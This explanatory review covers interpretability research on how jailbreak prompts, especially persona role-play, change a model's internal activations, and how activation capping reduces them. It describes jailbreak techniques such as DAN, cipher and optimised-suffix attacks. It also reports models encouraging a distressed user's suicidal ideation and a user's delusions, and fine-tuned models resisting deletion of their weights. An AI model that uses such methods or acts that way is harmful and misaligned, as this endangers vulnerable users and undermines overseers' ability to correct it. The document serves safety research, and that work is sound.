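# What jailbreak prompts change inside a language model, and whether the change can be detected

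## What would it mean for a jailbreak to leave a trace inside a model?

A jailbreak prompt is an input meant to make a language model give help that it was trained to refuse. A language model is a program that continues text, one short piece at a time. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with theft or a cyberattack. This training does not reliably delete what the model could already write. Certain wordings still get the model to produce the material it was trained to decline, and some of the best known ask it to play a character who follows different rules.

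Anyone with a copy of a model can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, compare them across prompts, and alter them mid-run. Researchers use this access to look for a latent signature, a measurable pattern in those numbers that distinguishes jailbreak prompts from other prompts. Every jailbreak leaves a trace in a trivial sense, because different text produces different numbers, but that trace may reflect only the prompt's topic, such as pirates. A signature is useful for detection if it recurs across differently worded jailbreaks and is absent from harmless prompts that resemble them. To explain why the model failed to refuse, researchers also need evidence that the pattern contributed to the failure.

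### Sorts of jailbreak prompt

*TASO* (2025) recounts that early jailbreaks were handwritten templates, such as the widely copied DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Writing them by hand does not scale, so researchers built programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the prompt-based techniques into seven families, including impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding and obfuscation. For studying what changes inside a model, a coarser division based on whether the harmful request still appears in plain words is more useful.

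A role-play jailbreak usually states the request plainly and surrounds it with a wrapper made up of a persona, a scenario and instructions. In a harmless paraphrase of one, the user tells the model that it is a ship's cook in a novel, that the cook answers whatever the crew asks and has never heard of any company's policies, and that the model must stay in character throughout. The user's question comes at the end. According to *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), persona prompts have no direct tie to a specific harmful intent, so an attacker can attach the same one to many requests. Experimenters can also run the same request with and without the wrapper, or combine the wrapper with a harmless question, such as one about fish stew.

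Other jailbreaks disguise the request by changing its form. The same paper lists translation into languages with little training text, ciphers, and words drawn as pictures out of keyboard characters. The model may fail to refuse these requests simply because safety training is typically weaker where training text is sparse. Another kind of jailbreak appends an optimised suffix to the request. A method called GCG searches for this suffix using a model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. The suffix contains no character or story and often looks like gibberish, and it tends to carry over poorly to models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect.

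These categories overlap. Some automatic methods build a fictional scenario and also reword the request until it looks innocent, so they are both wrappers and disguises.

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help according to a stated judge. The rate therefore depends on the judge. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had people label answers as harmful or safe and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.415 among the people alone and 0.378 with an automatic judge added to the panel. The automatic judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well.

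### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 13B chat, the model that Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied, has 40 layers. The vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

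Each layer reads the current vectors and adds something to them. Attention, one of the layer's two parts, moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The other part, a small network known as an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since both parts add their output to what was there before, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer *n* as a running sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

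*h*(*n*) = *h*(0) + [*A*(1) + *M*(1)] + … + [*A*(*n*) + *M*(*n*)]

Here *h*(0) is the token's starting vector, and *A* and *M* are what attention and the MLP add at each layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can isolate one part's contribution and remove it.

The position of the token also matters. Chat software places a few template tokens after the user's message to introduce the model's answer. These assistant-start tokens are the last ones the model processes before it generates the answer, and through attention their activations can draw on the whole prompt, including the wrapper. Many measurements on jailbreaks come from these tokens.

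A single number in an activation rarely stands for anything a person could name. Researchers have had more success with directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space along which some property varies. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, popular partly because the arithmetic is easy. Barez and colleagues rate it a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

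Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher runs a batch of harmful requests, records the activation at the last assistant-start token for each, and averages them to get (3, 1). The activations for a batch of harmless requests average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing by its length, 2, gives the unit direction (1, 0).

The researcher scores an activation by projecting it onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The harmful average scores 3 and the harmless average scores 1, so the midpoint is 2. A new prompt with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5, which is above the midpoint, so the prompt falls on the harmful side.

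The 4 did not affect the score, even though it places the new prompt far from both averages along the second axis. If role-play text moved activations along that axis, a researcher looking only at the first direction would not notice. They would have to compute a second direction from role-play prompts and plain ones. What a study finds inside a model therefore depends a good deal on which two sets of prompts it averaged.

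### Reading information out

The midpoint rule in the example is a simple probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether the request is harmful. Probes are usually linear, which means they learn a weight for each coordinate and compare the weighted sum with a threshold.

Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters built a direction from generic question pairs in which the model either affirms or denies that it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Projecting new activations onto this direction gave a score that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly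 chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; random guessing gives 50%.)

High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a feature that is only correlated with the label. If every jailbreak in the training set is long and every ordinary prompt is short, for example, the probe may be detecting length. A flexible classifier with thousands of coordinates can also fit meaningless patterns. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how far its accuracy on the real labels exceeds that baseline. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes. The standard for a detector is lower. A detector that flags the right prompts is useful even if the quantity it measures has no influence on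 the answer, provided the correlation holds on prompts that the designers never saw.

A probe finds only the property its trainer was looking for, and perhaps only some forms of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a direction built from examples of cats may fit only the kinds of cats in those examples, because the model may have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor.

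Sparse autoencoders let researchers study a model's activations without first choosing a property to look for. A researcher trains a second network to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, under a penalty that lets only a few be active at a time. Each direction is a sparse-autoencoder feature. People or other language models then name each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active. These names may not be fully reliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that can fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A feature labelled "role-play" might miss some role-play in the same way. They also warn that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce substantially different features.

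### Changing the computation

To test whether a pattern affects a model's answers, researchers alter the pattern and observe how the answers change. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a direction or a whole component, such as an attention head. Activation patching takes an activation recorded on one prompt and writes it into the model while it processes another.

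In the two-dimensional example, the new prompt was at (2.5, 4). Steering by −1.5 along the unit direction moves it to (1, 4). Ablating the direction moves it to (0, 4), where the first coordinate is below the harmless average, so ablation can produce activations that ordinary prompts do not. Patching in the first coordinate from a typical harmless run also gives (1, 4), using a value the model produced itself. If the model refused before the change and complies after it, the first coordinate had some influence on refusal. Continued refusal would not rule out that influence, since the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

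*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains which claims each kind of evidence supports, using refusal as its worked example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable at that layer. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, then that edit affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither finding justifies claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the result to hold for new jailbreaks. Claiming that the model would have refused a particular prompt if an activation had been different requires an intervention on that same run.

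*Who's asking?*, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses both reading and steering to study the user persona, meaning the model's estimate of the person it is talking to, as distinct from the character the model speaks as. On 100 slyly worded harmful queries, Llama 2 13B chat answered or began to answer 39%. Instructing it in the prompt to comply made almost no difference. Subtracting a direction for "this user is selfish" from the activations at layer 13 raised the response rate to 52%. Subtracting a direction for refusal raised it from the baseline to only about 42%, a relative increase of 7.7%. Changing how the model represents the user therefore had a larger effect than subtracting the refusal direction, at least with refusal vectors built the way this paper built them.

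They also took activations from intermediate layers and sent them to the output stage, skipping the layers in between. This often produced harmful content even where the complete model had refused. The best single layer had a response rate of only 40%, about the same as the intact model. The rate was 55% when a query counted as answered if any layer after the 13th produced an answer, but that method gives each query many chances. So a model's final text can omit material that its earlier layers carry.

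### The refusal direction

In the best-known use of these tools on refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations on a small set of harmful instructions and a small set of harmless ones, as in the example above. They did this at many layers and at several of the token positions after the instruction. The refusal direction is the one of these vectors that worked best when they intervened with it.

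Erasing the refusal direction from the residual stream of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, largely stopped them from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because these interventions changed the models' behavior both ways, they are far stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. The obvious measurement for later work on jailbreaks was whether a jailbreak prompt lowers the projection onto this direction.

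However, the two sets differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses, because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests. A difference of averages cannot separate these two differences, so the vector could represent recognition of harm, the disposition to refuse, or a blend. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that extracts harmfulness as a separate direction.

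Later work has challenged the word "single" in the title more than the experiment itself. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) treats refusal as a region of activation space that several closely related directions express together.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Ablating them had more distinct effects.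 When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

Even for safety, removing a direction does not always remove the behavior. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing refusal directions by increasing amounts, both in conversation and when the model was using software tools. In conversation, the model often kept refusing at every level of removal that left it usable. When it was using tools, it stopped refusing at lower levels. The refusal direction is best regarded as a strong influence on refusal that does not account for all of it.

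### What "self-understanding" could mean here

With the tools above, researchers can divide the idea that a role-play jailbreak changes a model's understanding of itself into separate quantities and measure each one.

One possible trace is a change in the character that the model represents itself as. A chat model plays the Assistant by default, and a wrapper prompts it to play another character. Researchers can look for a direction that separates the two and measure where a given prompt falls along it. One such direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from the average of many role-played characters to the Assistant.

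Another is whether the model registers the request as harmful. Here, "registers" means only that harmful and harmless requests produce reliably different activations, and that the request inside the wrapper still produces the kind that harmful requests do.

Another question is whether registering harm leads the model to refuse. Reading activations cannot settle this. A model might comply because it detects no harm, or because it detects harm but the next step fails, and the user sees the same compliant answer either way. Distinguishing the two cases requires an intervention, such as raising the harm signal during a jailbroken run to see whether the model then refuses.

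None of these quantities implies that a model is conscious or that it holds beliefs in the human sense. The literature uses the language of belief loosely. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write of inducing the model to "believe" that a user is altruistic, and *Minionese* refers to a model's "internal belief" that an input is harmful. The experimenters observed vectors and changes in behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn that people who look for familiar patterns risk projecting human concepts onto structure that may be quite alien. Describing a model as having a "self" carries this risk, because "self" is a very human concept.

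The ship's cook example shows how these quantities can change independently. If the character reading moves just as far when the crew asks for fish stew as when it asks for something dangerous, the movement marks role-play, which is usually innocent, and a detector built on it would flag people writing fiction. If the harm reading drops only when the cook is present, the wrapper has changed how the model represents the request, and the new character may be only the means of doing that. If neither reading changes and the refusal still disappears, the explanation must lie later in the computation, and the readings would give no evidence that the jailbreak rewrote the model's self.

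## Do persona jailbreaks move a model away from its default character?

Measuring whether playing the ship's cook moves a model away from the Assistant requires a scale with the Assistant at one end. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one for three open chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion parameters). They found that playing a role generally moves a model away from the Assistant end, and that pushing the model back toward that end makes persona jailbreaks fail more often.

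### Mapping the characters a model can play

The researchers listed 275 roles, including gamer, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they had another language model write five system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. They asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, leave room for its character to show. The researchers also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its default state, some with no system prompt and the rest with a neutral one, such as an instruction to respond as itself.

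A model told to play a ghost does not always play one, so a language model judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identified as an AI) and no role-play. The researchers discarded the responses with no role-play and kept a role if at least ten of its responses were full role-play or at least ten were partial. They treated the two kinds separately, so "robot" could yield one vector for full role-play and another for partial. Each role vector is the average of the residual stream at a middle layer, taken over every token of the responses. Each of the three models had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

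These averages come from the answer, not from the assistant-start tokens before it, so a role vector for a pirate reflects pirate vocabulary as well as whatever led the model to use it.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find structure among the vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The researchers call the space these components describe persona space. It has few important dimensions, with 4 components accounting for 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. On 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the total variation in activations. The rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the text.

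The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were similar in all three models, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two. The researchers had not used the default responses to compute the components, so they could check where the Assistant fell. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of the other nine they checked. This suggests that the biggest difference between the characters these models play is roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

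The later components were less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ranged from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it ranged from informal characters to systematic ones.

The Assistant Axis is simpler to calculate because, like the refusal direction, it is a difference of averages. The researchers subtracted the average of all the full role-play vectors from the average activation of the default responses. The resulting axis resembled the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the axis over the first component because the first component is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is related to the Llama model used in the main experiments, the first component did not clearly separate the Assistant from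 other characters.

Because the axis comes from role-play, any prompt that gets a model to role-play will probably lower the model's projection onto it. It is therefore not very surprising that a persona jailbreak moves the model along this axis. The Assistant's position at the extreme of the main component is more informative, since nothing in the calculation forced it. Shifting the activations directly and observing how the model's answers change is more informative still.

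### The axis before assistant training

If assistant training created the axis, a base model, meaning one that has not yet had that training, should lack it.

Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's role-play responses through the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The top three components matched those of the chat model with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and every role vector matched its counterpart at above 0.99. Some of this agreement is expected, because both models processed the same text. The base model evidently distinguishes these voices when it processes text written in them, but this does not mean it tended to speak as the Assistant.

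To test what the axis does in a base model, the researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". They collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other supportive professionals, and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. When the opening called for a self-description, the speakers became more friendly, kind and helpful.

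Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. On this account, a persona jailbreak moves the model from one character to another within a range it had already learned from ordinary text.

### Steering a model in and out of character

In the chat models, the researchers first tested whether the axis affects how fully a model takes on a role. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the model questions like who it was and where it came from. Without steering, the models usually still identified themselves as AI and offered to help with legal questions or code. With steering away from the Assistant, they took on the role more completely. In the role of an economist, for example, Qwen gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Gemma tended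 to take on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, and Qwen sometimes did too.

The jailbreaks came from a dataset by Shah and colleagues (2023), in which each prompt assigns the model a persona likely to go along with some kind of harm. The sample contained 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the questions with the persona, and to between 0.5% and 4.5% without it. A language model again judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

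This gap doesn't exactly measure how many refusals the personas overcame, because some of the questions are harmless on their own. One persona, a business owner known for evading taxes, is paired with a question about how to reduce overhead costs. Without the persona, a model gives ordinary business advice, which counts towards the low baseline even though the model refused nothing. In such cases the persona supplies the harmful meaning. Other questions in the set, such as one about running a successful ransomware attack, are plainly harmful by themselves and are closer to the ship's cook example.

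Steering towards the Assistant considerably reduced the rate of harmful answers in all three models. Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. The models mostly still answered, but harmlessly. As the tax-evading business owner, Qwen suggested negotiating with suppliers and outsourcing IT support. When given a hacker persona and asked about avoiding detection, it recommended multi-factor authentication. One might expect roughly these answers if steering had reduced the persona's influence on how the model interpreted the question, rather than restored its refusals.

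Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers a little, and strong steering degraded the text. The rates started at 65% or more, which left limited room for an increase. Even so, the increase is weaker evidence than the fall, because a strong enough push can make a model less safe for reasons unrelated to the character. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tested strong steering on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that even a neutral persona produced unsafe output on 28.8% of attempts. A persona high in conscientiousness and agreeableness reached 60.0%, compared with 25.6% for one that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, so the labels on the directions were a poor guide to what the steering did.

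A partial replication supports the main steering result. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other. They then attached a different jailbreak, a well-known prompt in which the model plays an amoral chatbot inside a story, to 315 unsafe requests in each of nine languages other than English. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. The effect therefore extends beyond the original study's prompts, and it occurs with requests that are harmful in themselves. However, the replication tested the same model,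 and it also relied on a language model as judge.

### From one turn to the next

Lu and colleagues also examined whether the position a model reaches without steering predicts how it will respond to a harmful request.

The researchers built conversations with two turns. In the first, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of 10 questions unrelated to the role, for a total of 2,750 openings. The researchers recorded the projection of the model's answer onto the Assistant Axis. They then continued each opening 440 times, each time with a different harmful question as the second turn. For each opening, they could compare the projection after the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

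Harmful answers were more common further from the Assistant, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model. In a straight-line fit, position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the correlation). Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

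Among these prompts, the model rarely gave harmful answers unless it had left the Assistant's region, but many characters outside that region were harmless. The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, and does little to distinguish an angel from a demon. The correlation also doesn't establish that the model's position on the axis caused the harmful answers. The role prompt was still in the conversation at turn two, and its wording could have produced both the low projection and the harmful reply.

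The most detailed evidence comes from a single conversation with Qwen, in which the first message told the model to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Its projection started far from the Assistant, and the model consistently gave unethical advice. Questions about the character's background lowered the projection, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, raised it. After enough such requests, the projection was back in the Assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, even though the jailbreak message was still in the conversation.

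This fits a pattern in the researchers' longer conversations. The content of the user's latest message strongly predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but it poorly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position. The model's position depends heavily on what the user is asking for at the moment, and ordinary questions can bring the Assistant back, so a persona jailbreak does not seem to switch the model permanently into another character. It is unclear how typical the information broker is, because the paper reports the rate of harmful answers for the 1,100 jailbreaks but not where those answers fell on the axis.

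### Drift without an attack

A model can also leave the Assistant's region when nobody has assigned it a character. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. To study it, they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. Each tested model had 100 conversations per topic with each of three simulated users, without a system prompt.

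In coding conversations, the models stayed in the Assistant's range throughout. Writing conversations were mostly stable, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular literary voices. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models drifted towards the role-playing end, whichever model played the user. Messages before low projections included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and complaints that it was still hedging. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations came before high projections.

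Some of this drift coincided with dangerous answers. In one simulated conversation, a user in distress grew attached to Llama, and the model's projection slowly fell. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened a conscious machine. Neither user had tried to jailbreak the model. Most people who talk about their feelings or machine consciousness get, at worst, a less Assistant-like reply, so a low projection would be a poor warning sign by itself.

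Models may not stay stable in coding conversations beyond 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 advanced models from 10 organisations using much longer coding-agent sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Some of the models drifted substantially, mainly in how they spoke and described themselves. Compressing the earlier conversation, a common way to save space, did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a reminder exchange of about 78 tokens largely did. The benchmark measured behaviour, so it is unknown whether those models also moved along an Assistant Axis.

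### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same push to every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving as the Assistant, and this can cost it some of its abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore designed a conditional version called activation capping, which acts only when the projection is too low. At each chosen layer it replaces the activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

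Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activation *h* onto it, and *τ* is the threshold. If the threshold is 5, an activation with a projection of 2 gives 2 − 5 = −3. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times *v* raises the projection to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 gives 7 − 5 = 2. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering by 3 units would raise the two projections to 5 and 10. Both methods leave the part of the activation at right angles to the axis unchanged at that layer.

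The name is a little confusing because the formula sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which uses the technique for a different purpose, calls an operation that raises low projections a "floor" and uses "cap" only for one that lowers high projections.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 responses from each model, some in its default state and others under different identities. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the projections fall below, gave the best compromise between safety and ability. It is close to the average for the default Assistant. Because the floor is near that average rather than at the bottom of the normal range, it probably also raises a fair number of activations in ordinary answers, though not by much.

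Capping one layer had little useful effect. The researchers had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, and the best results came from layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They report no capping results for Gemma.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, puts the fall at roughly 50% in its summary. Capping reduces harmful answers substantially but is far from a complete defence. The fall is relative to the starting rate, so if a model started between 65.3% and 88.5%, a 60% fall would leave between 26% and 35% of the jailbreaks working.

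Holding the models near their default character did not seem to make them less able. Tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence showed no overall loss, and some settings slightly raised some of the scores. These results are encouraging but have two weaknesses. The researchers chose the layers and threshold that did well on the same kinds of test they report, which tends to make the results look better than they are. The tests also consist mostly of tasks that a model would do as the Assistant anyway. The most likely drawbacks are worse fiction and duller role-play, which none of the four benchmarks measures.

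In the case studies, the researchers replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping, and Qwen was still willing to be an information broker, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. In the replayed conversation about machine consciousness, it responded more cautiously and stopped reinforcing the user's delusions. Capped Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress and suggested seeking support from other people.

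### Does the axis carry the jailbreak's effect?

The capping experiment keeps the prompt the same and changes only one component of the activations, at a few layers, and more than half of the harmful answers disappear. This suggests that a persona jailbreak works in part by lowering the projection onto this axis, or onto something that overlaps with it. The harmful answers that remain must depend on something else, perhaps on which character the model has moved towards.

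However, capping might reduce harmful answers without reversing the specific change the jailbreak made. The default responses that define one end of the axis come from a model with safety training, so they probably differ from the role-played ones in caution and formality as well as in character. Pushing a model toward that end might therefore make it safer in general, including against jailbreaks that use no persona.

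Some of the results are evidence against this. Steering towards the Assistant mostly produced redirected answers, with few extra refusals. In base models, which have had no safety training, steering in the same direction produced personas of helpful professionals. Steering the other way made Qwen claim to have a birthplace and a career. The axis clearly has something to do with character, but we don't know how much of the 60% comes from character and how much from caution.

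Two further experiments would help to separate them. One is to cap a model during jailbreaks that contain no character, such as ciphers or optimised suffixes, and see whether harmful answers fall by as much. The other is to apply an equally large push in an unrelated direction. Lu and colleagues used only persona-based jailbreaks, and the alternative direction they tried, the first principal component, closely resembles the axis, though capping along it worked less well. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and controls more carefully for a related problem. Adding any vector that overlaps with the axis will move the model along it to some extent, so the researchers steer individual sparse-autoencoder features and look for ones that move the model further along the axis than random features do.

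Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis in each of 31 languages and found that the axes differed a good deal. Similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish, 0.621 for Chinese and 0.378 for Swahili. Yet when they steered the model during a jailbreak, the language's own axis and the English one had nearly the same effect. Steering away from the Assistant produced, on average, 2.1 percentage points more harmful help with the language's own axis than with the English one, and strong steering towards the Assistant worked about equally well with either. Perhaps the effect comes mostly from what the axes share. It may also be that many directions push a model towards safe answers, and that the Assistant Axis is one of them.

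In the same experiments, the default character's position varied by language. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's default state fell below the threshold calculated for English, so a cap set at that threshold would alter answers even when the model was not playing a role. The gap was widest for languages with little text on the web. Because the default state in those languages is closer to the role-playing end, a jailbreak may not need to move the model as far, which would be consistent with jailbreaks succeeding more often in them. The evidence for that link is correlational, and no native speaker had checked the machine-translated prompts.

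## Is the thing that changes really the model's picture of itself?

When the ship's cook answers a question that the Assistant would refuse, the model's movement along the Assistant Axis has at least four possible explanations. The model may now represent itself as a cook (the self reading). It may represent the cook as a character in a text it is writing, as a novelist can voice a murderer without becoming one (the character reading). It may have revised its view of the user, who now seems to be someone writing a novel (the user reading). Or the wrapper may have made the model more willing to follow instructions, and the cook is incidental (the compliance reading). More than one of these readings could be true.

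### Observations that would separate the readings

Suppose a researcher puts the same dangerous question into four prompts. In the first, the model speaks as a cook. In the second, it narrates a scene in which a sailor asks a cook the question. The third describes the user as a novelist and doesn't mention a cook. The fourth only instructs the model to answer everything.

A pattern that represents the model's self should appear when the model speaks as the cook but not when it narrates one. A pattern that represents a character should appear in both cases. A change in how the model represents the user should appear with the novelist prompt, even though nobody in it is a cook. Willingness to comply should rise with the bare instruction, if that instruction works, and stay low when the model plays the cook and still refuses.

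The self and character readings are the hardest to tell apart, partly because speaking and narrating use different grammar, which changes the activations whichever reading is right. It would help to know whether the model still represents the Assistant while the cook is talking, much as a novelist writing a murderer's confession still knows who is writing. If features that normally mark the Assistant stayed active during the cook's lines, that would favour the character reading, and if they vanished, that would favour the self reading. The researcher would still have to change whatever pattern turned up and see whether the model refused again.

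No published study seems to have run this whole comparison. The evidence comes in pieces, from experiments that people designed for other purposes.

### Features for the Assistant in Claude 3 Sonnet

The self reading can be right only if the model has some internal representation of itself that a jailbreak could change. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the activations at its middle layer, and searched for features active on many prompts in the chat format.

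The feature that responded most reliably to that format responds, in ordinary text, to dialogue and the notion of an assistant. The passages that activate it most include a job interview and lines spoken by a game character. The researchers speculated that it plays an important role in representing the Assistant. To test this, they clamped the feature, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran. When a user asked who it was, Sonnet normally answered that it was an AI created by Anthropic. With the feature clamped to minus two times its usual maximum, it answered that it was a person who was there to help.

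So changing one feature changed how the model described itself, but the paper shows this for a single exchange with a harmless question. The feature is also active on conversations between other people, and the autoencoder's training text contained no data in Sonnet's chat format. Sonnet therefore appears to represent the Assistant partly with the feature it uses for any speaker in a transcript. If that is generally true of language models, their internal representations of themselves and of characters may not be sharply distinct.

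The researchers also asked Sonnet four questions about itself, such as how it felt and what was going on in its head. They discarded the features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features related to robots, ghosts and souls, confinement, service work, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. One was for fictional characters who discover that they are fictional, and another was for people who say they are fine without meaning it. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the Assistant draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised.

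They warned that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that the model has malicious goals, and that an active feature for consciousness does not imply that it is conscious. For example, the model might use a feature for emotions to tell a user that it has no emotions. They did not examine jailbreaks, but they listed which features become active during one as a question for later work.

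### A self-concept measured only in answers

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, studied what a model's "I" refers to. They fine-tuned five open models (trained them further on a small set of examples), making five versions of each. Each version learned a different definition of itself: its weights (the numbers that training sets), the process currently running, its family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each definition stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no preferences or value judgements.

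The models then had to choose between options in invented situations. Versions trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Versions that identified with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. In 14 of the 20 comparisons involving something the model did not identify with, it rejected the change less often than before, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general.

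A model's definition of itself can evidently affect choices not mentioned in its training. But Hao and Ho tested this only with forced-choice scenarios, none of which was a jailbreak, and they did not measure the model's internal states. They also installed each definition by changing the model's weights, which a jailbreak prompt leaves unchanged.

The study is still useful here because it makes the phrase "picture of itself" more precise. What "I" refers to is separate from which character is speaking. A model playing the ship's cook might give its usual answer to a question about deleting its weights. If it did, the jailbreak would have altered its voice, and perhaps its conduct, without changing its self-concept in this sense. Asking such questions during a jailbreak would be an easy experiment.

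### Characters learned from fiction

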